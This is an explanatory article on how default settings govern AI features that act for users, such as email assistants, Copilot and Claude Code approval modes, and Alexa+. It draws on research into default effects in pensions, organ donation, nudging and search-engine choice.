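# Governing AI features that act for users by default

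## What a default-on agentic feature is

An agentic feature is a part of a program that uses AI to choose and carry out actions for the user, beyond producing text or suggestions. For example, an email program might answer messages, and a code editor might run commands and change files. A default is the state a setting has when the user has made no choice about it. A default-on feature is active from the day it arrives unless the user opts out by turning it off. A default-off feature stays inactive until the user opts in. Vendors can also avoid setting a default by requiring an active choice, in which the user must pick an option before continuing and none is preselected.

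Default settings used to determine mostly how a program looked or what data it sent to its maker. In an agentic feature, a setting the user never changed can lead to a sent letter or a payment. The setting that turns the feature on is easily confused with the one that lets it take a particular action without asking. A user may want the feature but still want to approve its spending.

### From suggesting to acting

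In a hypothetical example, the vendor of an email program with one million users adds an assistant in an update. The assistant is on for everyone who hasn't made a choice about it. It reads incoming mail, files messages into folders, sends replies, and pays invoices with the user's saved bank card.

Such software works at four levels: it suggests, drafts, takes actions the user can reverse, or takes actions the user cannot reverse. At the first level, the program offers three short replies under a message, and nothing happens unless the user clicks one. At the second, it writes a full reply and leaves it in the drafts folder. Features at these two levels are only generative, because they produce text but leave the sending to the user. Filing a message is at the third level. It is a mild action because the user can drag the message back. Sending the reply and paying an invoice are at the fourth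 level.

The line between reversible and irreversible actions is not always clear. Some email programs hold a sent message for a few seconds so that the sender can recall it, and deleted mail often stays in a bin for weeks. Filing is reversible only if the user notices it. If the assistant moves a tax demand into a folder nobody opens, the user can move it back in July but will already have missed the June deadline. A more useful category for writing rules is the consequential action, which is hard to undo and spends money, makes a contract, sends or publishes something, deletes something, or opens private data. Sending and paying normally qualify, but filing usually doesn't.

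Letting a feature do more on its own takes little new technology. A model that can draft a reply can send one as soon as the vendor connects it to the send command. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and separately from its capability. They define autonomy as how far developers intend the agent to operate without the user's involvement. They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator has more autonomy but less agency than one that has many tools and stops to ask for feedback.

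Feng and colleagues also propose a scale of five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The scale and the ladder measure different things. Paying an invoice is on the top rung of the ladder whether the user approves the payment beforehand or only sees it happen, but the user is an approver in the first case and an observer in the second. The vendor usually decides which level a new user starts at, though a proposal in the EU would make users choose an agent's autonomy themselves.

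### Four things a default can settle

A default can settle whether an agentic feature is present in a program, whether it runs in the background, whether it may start tasks, and whether it may finish them without asking. Calling the feature "on" doesn't specify which of these the default allows. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) includes counterparts to all four in its taxonomy of the preferences that users of AI agents should be able to express and have respected. Part of the taxonomy concerns what data an agent collects and how it uses them. The rest concerns the agent's conduct. It distinguishes consent to adding AI from consent to its being active, since a person may want an agent available but idle, and it treats unprompted activity and the authority to make decisions alone as two further matters.

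In the email program, these can all vary independently. The vendor could ship the assistant as a button that does nothing until the user presses it. It could let the assistant read mail in the background, but only to answer questions about it. It could let the assistant start a reply whenever a message arrives, then stop at a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one particular action just before it happens. Or it could let the assistant send the reply without asking. A user who tires of prompts might prefer a standing permission, which is a rule set in advance for a whole kind of action. For example, the assistant could be allowed to file anything but never to pay a new supplier, and have to refer all other payments back to the user.

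A familiar complaint about software is that it overreaches, meaning it does more than the user asked. This complaint is harder to state when the software has permission to start tasks itself. If a user asks an assistant to pay the electricity bill and it also pays the gas bill, it has clearly overreached. If it pays both bills without being asked, there is no request to compare the payments with, only a setting that the user may never have seen.

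Kochar and colleagues built a small demonstration of how such settings can affect what an agent does. A user asks an agent to book a weekend trip. This involves searching for flights, holding a hotel room, buying a non-refundable ticket and sending passport details to the airline, and the platform adds fare tracking and a newsletter sign-up on its own. In one run, the platform's default permissions counted as the user's consent, and four of the six actions went ahead without approval. In the other run, they did not count, so the agent had to ask before doing anything the user had not explicitly allowed, and it declined the action if the user was away. The researchers wrote the scenario and the permissions themselves, so the four-of-six result is not an estimate of how AI travel agents on the market behave. It does show that changing what counts as consent can change which purchases happen,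 even when the task and tools stay the same.

The taxonomy reflects two norms. The first is that no vendor should integrate an agent without genuine consent, and the taxonomy singles out automatically enabling AI features during software updates as a surreptitious practice. The second is that an agent should, by default, start no task on a user's behalf. Someone who rejects both norms can still use the distinctions.

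### Who sets the default, and when

Everyone starts with the vendor's default unless the vendor requires them to choose. In a workplace, an administrator can override the default for all employees, who can then change any settings the administrator leaves open. So an assistant may be answering an employee's mail without the employee, or even the administrator, having decided that it should.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store and review code, shows how much depends on what happens when an administrator makes no choice. In companies that buy its AI assistant, Copilot, an enterprise administrator sits above the owners of separate organisations. On 4 November 2025 GitHub (2025) corrected a fault so that an organisation's policy would default to Disabled if the enterprise administrator had left that policy unconfigured. Organisations that had already set the affected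 policies to Enabled kept that setting, to avoid interrupting their service. A day earlier GitHub (2025) had given administrators a switch for agent mode in the code editor, which until then had been on for all users. The switch was set to Enabled by default, again "to prevent disruption". Avoiding disruption is a sensible reason in each case, but it favours whatever is already running, so a vendor that turns a feature on early can later use the same reason to keep it on.

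A default can take effect when someone first uses a program or when the program is updated. At first use, the vendor has the user's attention and could ask whether they want the feature. At an update, the user chose the program some time ago, perhaps before it could act at all, and may not notice the new feature. The email assistant arrived through an update. Its take-up, meaning the share of users for whom the feature is on, is 100 per cent that morning, before anyone has made a choice, and would be zero under opt-in. Take-up may not fall far afterwards, judging by how few Firefox users switched AI off in that browser.

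A change of plan can also give users an agent, though it is the route people are least likely to think of. In a notice listed on the page of *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents*, GitHub offers Copilot for every licensed user as part of the GitHub subscription to some enterprises that previously managed Copilot licences separately. An employee could get an agent because someone in purchasing signed a different contract. Whether the agent is then on depends on the policies above.

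### Current practice

Within a year of the November 2025 correction, GitHub had moved towards treating silence as consent, starting with the choice of AI models. Administrators had previously turned on each new model by hand. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), published on 29 July, announced that new models would be on by default, with a single control for opting out. Administrators had 28 days to set the policy before it took effect on 26 August. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and models that require data retention stayed off by default, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026). The policy is not itself agentic, because it controls which models do the work without specifying what that work may be.

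According to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026), which quotes GitHub's documentation, GitHub announced on 24 September that generally available Copilot features would follow a global default from 22 October. Administrators on the Business and Enterprise plans could enable the features, disable them, or leave the choice to each organisation, but the default was initially set to Enabled. The documentation states, "If you don't take action, unconfigured features will be enabled on October 22." Settings that administrators had already chosen explicitly did not change, preview features stayed opt-in, and a banner showed administrators how many policies they had yet to configure. GitHub later described the roll-out as gradual.

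Whether this policy turns on an agentic feature by default depends on which of its features one considers. It covers code review, where Copilot comments on proposed changes, a task close to drafting. It also covers connections to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking an AI agent to outside tools and data. Switching on these connections can widen what an agent is able to do. Digital Matters also points to the command-line version of Copilot, which can run commands on a programmer's machine and is plainly agentic. The new default makes all these features available to employees, but does not by itself allow any of them to act without asking. The 2025 agent mode is the clearer example of an agentic feature that was on for everyone.

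The mixture arises partly because vendors bundle features. On 28 August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's cloud agent and its chat on the website and in the mobile app would merge into one experience under one policy. This gives administrators less precise control than before if they want staff to have the chat, which answers questions, but not the agent, which does work.

Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt*, reported on 6 July that after a backlash Microsoft would let users turn off Copilot, Facilitator and Recap in Teams, its program for meetings and workplace chat. These tools mostly summarise meetings, take notes and answer questions, so the case largely concerns generative features rather than agentic ones. It also concerns the right to opt out, which doesn't help users who never open the settings.

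Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, raises the question of whether an agent should act without asking by default. Its presence is hardly in dispute, because users install it in order to have an agent. But Kochar and colleagues found in the autumn of 2026 that it starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions, gives approval in place of the user. On 26 October, GitHub (2026) released a very similar mode for Copilot called "assisted permissions", in which a language model examines each request to run a command, open a web address or reach a file path. Requests it finds clearly safe proceed, and the user must approve the rest. Both products are fully agentic, but Claude Code uses automated approval by default, whereas Copilot users must select it from a menu that also offers manual approval and a setting that allows everything.

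### How far vendors document their defaults

These cases are known because someone documented them. Kochar and colleagues audited AI products in October 2026 to find out how often vendors do so. They took the ten largest technology companies and the ten most valuable AI companies from published rankings, and added xAI and DeepSeek because their chatbots were among the most used. Four of the 22 companies had no suitable product, which left 30 products from 18 companies. The researchers used a language model to collect privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, had a separate AI agent recheck each page, and then reviewed the pages themselves. They listed every documented control that lets a user, administrator or developer stop or limit a data practice or a behaviour of the AI.

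They found 788 controls. Only 40 per cent had a documented default, and the share fell to 19 per cent for opt-outs that the user must request from the company. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a button that deletes old data has no meaningful default. But excluding all 73 deletion controls and the 34 procedures for making requests under privacy law raises the share only to about 46 per cent, even assuming that none of them had a documented default.

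Products document controls for some of the four things a default can settle more often than for others. Each figure below is the number of products with at least one documented control, out of those to which the control applies.

| What the control does | Products |
|---|---|
| Turns an AI feature on or off | 18 of 22 |
| Stops proactive suggestions and background AI | 8 of 24 |
| Pauses or deletes scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 |
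| Requires approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |

Vendors document a plain on-off switch far more often than a way to keep a feature but stop it from running unprompted. With so few products, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for 8 of 24, calculated by the study's method, is about 18 to 53 per cent. A product counts in the last row if it offers an approval setting anywhere, even if that setting is off by default.

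The audit covers only documentation, so a listed control may not work as its help page describes. The researchers worked from the United States and could have missed controls offered only elsewhere, as well as some behind a login or an enterprise contract. Automated retrieval may also have overlooked pages. Users who already have the product may therefore be able to find some of the missing defaults on a settings screen that the audit did not reach.

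## How much defaults change what people do

Researchers measure a default's influence by comparing take-up when people must opt out with take-up when they must opt in. If 80 per cent of customers keep a feature that starts on, but only 30 per cent turn it on when it starts off, the default effect is 50 percentage points. Both groups had the same options, so for roughly half the customers, the vendor's default determines whether the feature is on. Most of the evidence comes from pensions, organ donation, health care and shopping, and much of it predates software that acts for its users.

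### The pension and organ donation studies

The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published the best-known pension study in 2001. A large American company had required new employees to opt in to its retirement savings plan. In 1998 it began enrolling new hires automatically unless they objected. By mid-1999, 86 per cent of those hired after the change were in the plan, against 49 per cent of those hired the year before, who had had longer to join. At equal lengths of service, the gap was closer to 50 percentage points. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) describe employees as "50% more likely" to take part, which probably refers to this gap.

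The company also chose a default contribution of 3 per cent of pay and a default investment in a low-risk money market fund. Most of the automatically enrolled savers kept both, although hardly anyone hired earlier had chosen that combination. The default therefore affected how people saved as well as whether they did. Madrian and Shea did not assign employees at random, but it is hard to think of another difference between recruits from consecutive years that would produce such a large jump.

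In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. One group read that residents were not donors by default (opt-in), another read that they were (opt-out), and a third had to choose without a default. Changing the default took a mouse click. In the opt-in group 42 per cent agreed to donate, compared with 82 per cent in the opt-out group and 79 per cent in the group with no default. If the third group's choices show what people wanted, opt-in kept out many willing donors, while opt-out added few unwilling ones. The choice was hypothetical, though, and the groups were small, with about 54 people in each if they were split evenly.

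Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where organ donors had to register, between 4 and 28 per cent of people had done so. In seven countries with presumed consent, where everyone is a donor unless they register an objection, the rates ranged from 86 to almost 100 per cent. This famous comparison is weak evidence of what people wanted, because they counted sign-ups in the opt-in countries and missing objections in the others. Someone who had never heard of the register counted as a refusal in Germany and as consent in Austria.

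### Why people stay with a default

Changing a default takes effort, and people easily put off even a small effort. An employee can spend years intending to join a pension plan next month. Reminders may not be enough. When the Netherlands created its donor register in 1998, it sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million, and the consent rate did not change. But effort cannot be the whole explanation, because Johnson and Goldstein found a 40-point gap in consent between opt-in and opt-out defaults online, where switching took one click. The gap between countries was larger, nearly 60 points, and they suggested that forms, phone calls and letters made switching harder there. Countries differ in many other ways, so the larger gap is only weak evidence that effort matters.

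A default can also look like a recommendation. A new employee may assume that the company would not enrol staff in a bad plan. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe a 2017 study by David Tannenbaum and others in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever set them. Distrust does not change how much effort it takes to switch, so the result suggests that people follow defaults partly because they take them as advice.

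People may also use the default as the reference point for judging the alternatives. They tend to feel losses more than equal gains, so giving up something they already seem to have can feel worse than never getting it. In a 2010 experiment cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues, Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel arbitrarily labelled one policy option the "status quo", and people found that option more attractive. The label didn't save anyone effort, but it may have worked partly as a recommendation, since people might assume there is a good reason for an existing policy.

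Finally, people may not notice that they have a choice. Experiments are a poor way to test this because the researcher normally presents the choice to participants. The nearest evidence comes from studies that tell people about a default or its purpose and check whether it still works. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), disclosure does not change how susceptible people are. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, are more cautious. Most of the studies they pooled tested defaults online with little at stake, and only two tested a meaningful intervention in the field. Because participants in such studies are told about the default, the results can show that defaults work on people who know about them, but not how many people in ordinary life never find out.

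### The average effect and the spread around it

Jachimowicz and colleagues searched for studies, up to May 2017, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. They found 58 data sets with 73,675 participants, more than half of whom were in one trial of German household energy tariffs. They expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The average was 0.68, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 data sets where people answered yes or no, opt-out raised take-up by an average of 27 percentage points. That is a big effect, but much smaller than the pension and organ donation figures people usually quote.

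The 27 points are the average gap between opt-out and opt-in defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with active choice, where there is no default, so their average cannot show how much of the gap comes from opt-out bringing people in and how much from opt-in keeping them out. In Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment, nearly all of the gap came from opt-in, but the reverse could be true in a population that disliked the option.

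Results varied greatly across the 58 studies. Forty-six found a clear positive effect, ten found no clear effect, and two found that the opt-out version significantly lowered take-up. About 98 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Nearly two-thirds of the variation was between studies in the same article, so the same research team can get very different results from one default to the next.

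Jachimowicz and colleagues tested whether the subject of the choice and the design of the default explained why some defaults have larger effects than others. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and, less certainly, smaller for environmental choices. Two trained coders also rated how far each design seemed to imply a recommendation, make switching hard, or present the default as the existing state of affairs. Effects were larger where the coders saw a recommendation or an existing state. The difficulty of switching made no detectable difference, but it hardly varied across the studies, and the coders were judging from descriptions. Accounting for all these factors reduced the share of variation due to real differences only from 98 to 92 per cent, so a vendor or regulator planning a default has little basis for predicting how strong its effect will be.

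Studies that vary effort provide better evidence that it affects what people do. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) reports an average *d* of 0.67 for making an option less convenient, based on five results, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.19. For defaults, it reports 0.58, based on 14 results, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. The defaults estimate is similar in direction and size to that of the larger meta-analysis, but its interval is wide enough to include a small effect.

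### The dispute over publication bias

Published averages can be too high because researchers and journals favour experiments that worked. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this by looking for gaps in the spread of results. They found signs that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, and filling the gaps raised the average to 0.80. They urged caution because a related statistical test can mislead when results vary this much.

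Researchers disagree more sharply about nudges in general. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that forbids nothing and leaves financial incentives much the same. Defaults, reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with neighbours are all nudges. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults alone was 0.62. They found signs of publication bias but still concluded that nudges work.

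Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the corrected data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They averaged several statistical models, some of which estimate how much less likely unsuccessful results are to be published, and the overall effect fell to 0.04. They also reported separate results for three broad kinds of nudge: "information", which covers how options are described; "assistance", which helps people follow through on intentions; and "structure", which covers how options are arranged, including defaults.

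| Kind of nudge | *d* before correction | *d* after correction | *d* after correction, using only each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

For information and assistance, the evidence favoured no average effect. For structure it was inconclusive: the corrected estimate was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the data were about three times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none (last column). Maier and colleagues gave no separate figure for defaults, and structure also includes other techniques, such as changing the range of options. Their article is good evidence against expecting much from a typical information leaflet. It does not refute the default effect, but the fall from 0.58 after correction is a reason to doubt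 that the uncorrected averages for defaults are exactly right.

Other critics of the average effect reported for nudges made an exception for defaults. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They named defaults as one of the few nudges that could be expected to have large and consistent effects. They based this on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. The research groups also overlap, as Goldstein was one of the critics and Johnson helped write the meta-analysis.

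There is dispute over whether the corrected nudge average means much. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that both reanalyses assumed that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative results. The same data are also consistent with most nudges helping slightly, a few helping a lot, and negative effects being rare. Using only the positive results and a method without the bell-curve assumption, Replication Index estimated a mean *d* of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. An average of zero therefore does not prove that every nudge fails. But 0.37 is too optimistic as a forecast, because nobody designing a nudge knows in advance that the result will be positive.

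The research blog Data Colada argues that neither the original average nor the corrected one is meaningful, because each combines studies that are too different from one another. The same objection applies to the 27-point figure for defaults, which combines results on organ donation, energy tariffs and flu vaccination.

Researchers can avoid publication bias by counting every trial an organisation has run. DellaVigna and Linos did this in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) for two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government. Across 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in similar academic papers. They attributed about 70 per cent of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

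The 1.4-point figure does not apply to defaults. In their working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) excluded default changes from the main analysis, which meant dropping just two nudges in one trial. The units mostly sent letters and emails, and institutional constraints largely prevented them from changing defaults. The study therefore shows how badly a published average can mislead, but not whether the published average for defaults is misleading. Nobody seems to have assembled an equally complete record for defaults. Software companies could switch a setting for millions of users and count the results, but they have little reason to publish the trials.

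### From a recorded choice to an outcome

A default may have a large, well-measured effect on what a register or payroll system records but a much smaller effect on the result that matters, as organ donation shows. Johnson and Goldstein also examined actual donations from deceased donors between 1991 and 2001, allowing for differences in transplant facilities, education and religion. They estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16 per cent. In a separate analysis of 1999 data, which covered more eastern European countries, the estimated increase was 56 per cent. Either increase would save many lives, but both are much smaller than the rise in recorded consent from under 28 per cent to over 85 per cent.

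Registering as a donor does not always lead to a transplant. In most countries the family makes the final decision, regardless of the register. Doctors may hesitate to treat silence as consent, and there may be no suitable recipient. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many, and stresses investment in the health services that recover organs. The estimates also come from comparing countries, and those that adopt presumed consent may already take transplants seriously.

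Similarly, enrolling more employees in a pension plan does not necessarily raise average savings. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) examined automatic enrolment at three large firms. More employees saved, but many stayed at a low default contribution in a cautious fund, including some who would have saved more if they had chosen for themselves. The two effects on average accumulated savings roughly cancelled out, though fewer employees had no savings.

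In 2024 Choi, Laibson and three co-authors returned to the question in *Smaller than We Thought?*, using data from nine company plans. People often change jobs, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. Once both are taken into account, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by about 0.6 per cent of income. A study that covers only the first year or two includes the enrolment but misses most of the withdrawals. The default got people to join and stay in the plan while they were employed, but it had much less effect on how much they eventually saved.

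Turning on an agentic feature is a recorded choice, like registering as an organ donor. But the recorded choice may affect what happens more directly, because the software can act on the setting, whereas a donation also depends on the family and the hospital.

### When defaults are strong or weak

Defaults probably have the most influence on people who have not decided what they want. When Virginia required residents to say whether they would donate organs, about 24 per cent of the first million said they were undecided. An opt-in or opt-out rule would have decided for them. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people with strong preferences resist defaults, and that this might explain the weaker results for environmental choices, but they had no data on how strongly participants felt. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the effect of a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted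 the option. The two ideas are compatible, because a default can help people do what they already intended and settle matters they have never considered, yet fail with people who firmly want something else.

Whoever sets a default has more direct control over how hard it is to switch than over the other conditions that shape its effect. Chile at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. The formal right to refuse is the same either way, but fewer people will use it if they need a notary. A firm that dislikes a default imposed by law may instead work hard to make switching easy, as American banks did with overdrafts.

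A default works partly as advice, so its effect depends on how much people trust whoever set it. People who trust their employer may accept its pension plan without reading about it, while people who suspect a seller may look for a catch. Distrust can even lead people to treat a default as a warning. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite work in which an opt-out design reduced take-up of the preselected option. But suspicion protects people only if they notice the default and can find the setting.

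Time to think can weaken a default considerably. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) combines four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, with four pilot studies. It reports that preselecting the desired action had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or no effect when they had longer. This does not fit well with the conclusion in *Emotion Beyond Bias* that nudges work equally well on quick and careful thinking, and it cannot explain why employees with months to reconsider stayed in their pension plans. The most likely reason for the difference is that the experiments put a question in front of people and gave them longer to answer it, while an employee with a year to change a pension contribution may not spend even five minutes thinking about it.

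## What low opt-out rates show when software acts

Mozilla introduced a setting called "Block AI enhancements" in version 148 of its Firefox web browser, as Quabeck (2026) describes in *Thin Line*. Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo (2026), reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that in the months that followed, about 1 per cent of users turned AI off completely and 3 per cent turned off specific AI features.

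The switch is easy to find. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), Mozilla describes a single toggle in the General Settings panel that blocks current and future AI features. Enzor-DeMeo calls it a mistake to conclude that people love AI, though a vendor could take the figures to mean that 99 per cent of users are content to have it in their browser. Enzor-DeMeo cites a survey in which 59 per cent of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Like the opt-out figures, that survey is weak evidence of whether people want AI features, since someone can distrust AI companies and still like a translation button. Many Firefox users did value translation, and they were more likely to turn off features that seemed closer to generative AI. An agentic feature might put off more people than translation or generative features do.

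Surveys produce higher figures. DuckDuckGo (2026), a search company that promotes itself on privacy, reported that about 13 per cent of the US adults it polled say they disable AI features in their search engine or browser. This is consistent with Mozilla's lower figure, because someone who turned off one feature in any product could answer yes.

### Why few opt-outs do not measure approval

Let *o* be the share of users who switch a feature off, *q* the share who object to it, and *k* the share of objectors who notice it, find the switch and use it. If only objectors switch it off, then

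*o* = *qk*

Suppose the opt-out rate (*o*) is 1 per cent, as in Firefox. If half of all objectors opt out (*k* = 50 per cent), 2 per cent of users object. If only one objector in twenty opts out (*k* = 5 per cent), 20 per cent object. The opt-out rate sets a minimum for the share of users who object (*q*), because *k* cannot exceed 100 per cent, but no useful maximum.

A *k* of 5 per cent is plausible because an objector has to get through several steps to opt out. If half notice the feature, half of those find the switch, and a fifth of those use it, *k* is 5 per cent. When there is no switch, *k* is zero, however many people object. According to *Imposing AI* (2025), the exercise-tracking app Strava introduced AI comments on users' activities with no way to turn them off.

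One study shows that an AI feature can come or go without most users being able to tell. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows with many search results. They recruited 1,065 Americans and installed an extension in their browsers. For two weeks, 396 of them saw Google as usual, while for another 374 the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95 per cent of people in both groups either noticed no change or were unsure. However, the researchers had designed the extension to be inconspicuous, and people may notice a new feature more easily than a missing one.

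For the remaining participants, the extension sent every search to Google's conversational AI Mode, a change that was hard to miss. They dropped out of the study at a much higher rate, and some installed other extensions to get around the change. They also had more to object to in AI Mode, so noticing the change explains only part of the difference.

People can also miss a warning. noyb, a European privacy campaign group, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany after the company began training AI on their personal data. In noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), 40 per cent of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app and 39 per cent of Facebook users remembered the email. noyb was considering a class action against Meta, so it had an interest in low figures. The 7 per cent in the title does not show that everyone else objects. Some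 may be indifferent, and *q* counts only people who object.

### An experiment with search engines

Google and Bing offer a better test, because researchers have compared what people do under a default with what they pick when they must choose. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users in spring 2024 and recorded their searches for two months. About 96 per cent of the 1,461 final participants started out using Google. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to four groups.

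| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1 per cent |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default, then helped them set it | About 2 per cent |
| Default change | Offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then left them alone | 73 per cent during the two days, 44 per cent after two weeks, 40 per cent after four |
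| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then required an active choice | 60 per cent during the two weeks, 22 per cent at the end |

Only 1.2 per cent of Google users switched to Bing when they had to choose, so they had mostly stayed with Google because they preferred it, at least given what they knew about Bing. Most Bing users were on Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, and 14 per cent of them switched to Google when they had to choose. That group had only 32 Bing users, so the figure is very imprecise. Still, both Google and Bing users had been staying with their search engines before the experiment, so counting how many switched would not have shown that Bing users were less satisfied.

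The default-change group allows a rough estimate of *k*. Among those who took the $10 and switched, Bing's share was still 46 per cent after two months. When Allcott and colleagues asked a sample of those who had stayed why, 38 per cent said they preferred Bing, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. So out of every 100 people who switched to Bing, about 54 went back to Google and about 19 stayed only through neglect. If those 73 are the objectors, roughly three-quarters of them acted.

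That is much higher than 5 per cent, but these people had agreed to the change, been paid for it, and learned where the setting was. A user whose email program gains an assistant in an update has none of those advantages. Still, a quarter of the objectors did nothing for two months. The researchers' statistical model gave a similar result. It put the share of users who never reconsidered their search engine at 34 per cent, with an interval of 20 to 41 per cent, and the effort of switching at the equivalent of less than a cent for the typical user.

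### Estimating objection with an active choice

A vendor could estimate *q* for its own feature in much the same way, by randomly assigning some users to have the feature on by default and giving the rest an active choice between on and off. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the share who refuse in the active-choice group estimates the share who object in both. If 12 per cent refuse when asked but only 1 per cent of the default-on group opt out, *k* is about 8 per cent. With 1,000 people in the active-choice group, the 95 per cent interval for *q* would run from about 10 to 14 per cent, enough to rule out the idea that hardly anyone objects.

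The random assignment matters because people who choose to take part can differ from users as a whole. In an open online poll run by DuckDuckGo, about 85 per cent of voters opposed AI. But the poll had spread widely among opponents of AI, and TechSpot reported that the company had no practical way to separate its users from other voters. When DuckDuckGo asked its own users, they split roughly evenly.

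An active choice can still overstate how many people object, because those who don't care must pick something. In the search experiment, offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31 per cent, which shows that many had only weak preferences. A vendor could account for this by adding a "don't mind" option or asking how strongly people feel.

People may also refuse a feature because they have never tried it. Requiring them to choose again after a few weeks of use would show how much experience changes their minds. For an agentic feature, the vendor would need to ask separately which actions the software may take without approval.

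### When a low opt-out rate does reflect approval

Some people leave a feature on because it is useful, and the search experiment supports this explanation as well as the sceptical one. Nearly all the Google users kept Google when they had to choose. Some people also came to prefer Bing after using it. At the end of the study, Bing had 22 per cent of searches in the switch-bonus group and 2.5 per cent in the active-choice group, although people in both had made an active choice. The main difference was that many in the switch-bonus group had used Bing for two weeks. In a follow-up survey of those who stayed with it, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected. A default-on feature could likewise gain satisfied users who would have refused it at first.

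For the same reason, a low opt-in rate does not measure disapproval. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to select one from a menu. OpenAI then began choosing the model for them. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by Willison (2025), daily use of reasoning models rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent of free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent of users on the paid Plus plan. Some of these people would probably have liked reasoning models earlier but did not know when to select one.

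The increase does not show how many of them wanted it, though. OpenAI later withdrew the automatic choice from free users and made a fast model their default again. The Decoder suggests that most people did not want to wait several minutes for an answer. Usage under a default is as hard to interpret as a low opt-out rate because in both cases the vendor made the choice.

### How actions differ from a single choice

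A search engine shows its results every time someone uses it, so a dissatisfied user gets regular reminders to switch. But when a default lets software act, one unchanged setting can authorise thousands of actions, and the user may not see any of them. An assistant that files messages in the background gives its user little reason to think about the setting. Opting out also doesn't undo the action that prompted it. A user who turns the assistant off after it pays a fraudulent invoice is counted as an opt-out, but may not recover the money.

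Amazon's voice assistant Alexa+, which the company says can "get a wide range of things done on your behalf", raises these problems. In January 2026 Amazon began moving Prime members to Alexa+ automatically, and Android Authority reported that they could return to the old version only after the upgrade. Many who complained on Reddit had noticed the change only when Alexa sounded or behaved differently, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*. People who complain online are not a representative sample, but a changed rule about which emails to answer would be much harder to notice than a changed voice.

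Modern Retail's *Amazon says customers make three times more purchases using Alexa+* (2026) reported the company's shopping figures. The increase may mean that Alexa+ makes shopping easier, or that keen shoppers were among the first to use it. It does not show how many purchases customers regretted.

Actions can also affect people who never had access to the setting. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, searches that would normally bring up an AI summary led to an average of 0.61 clicks on outside websites when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when it appeared, a reduction of 38 per cent. Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8 per cent in a later summary of their work. Publishers lost visitors when the AI summary appeared, although users rated their searches about the same either way.

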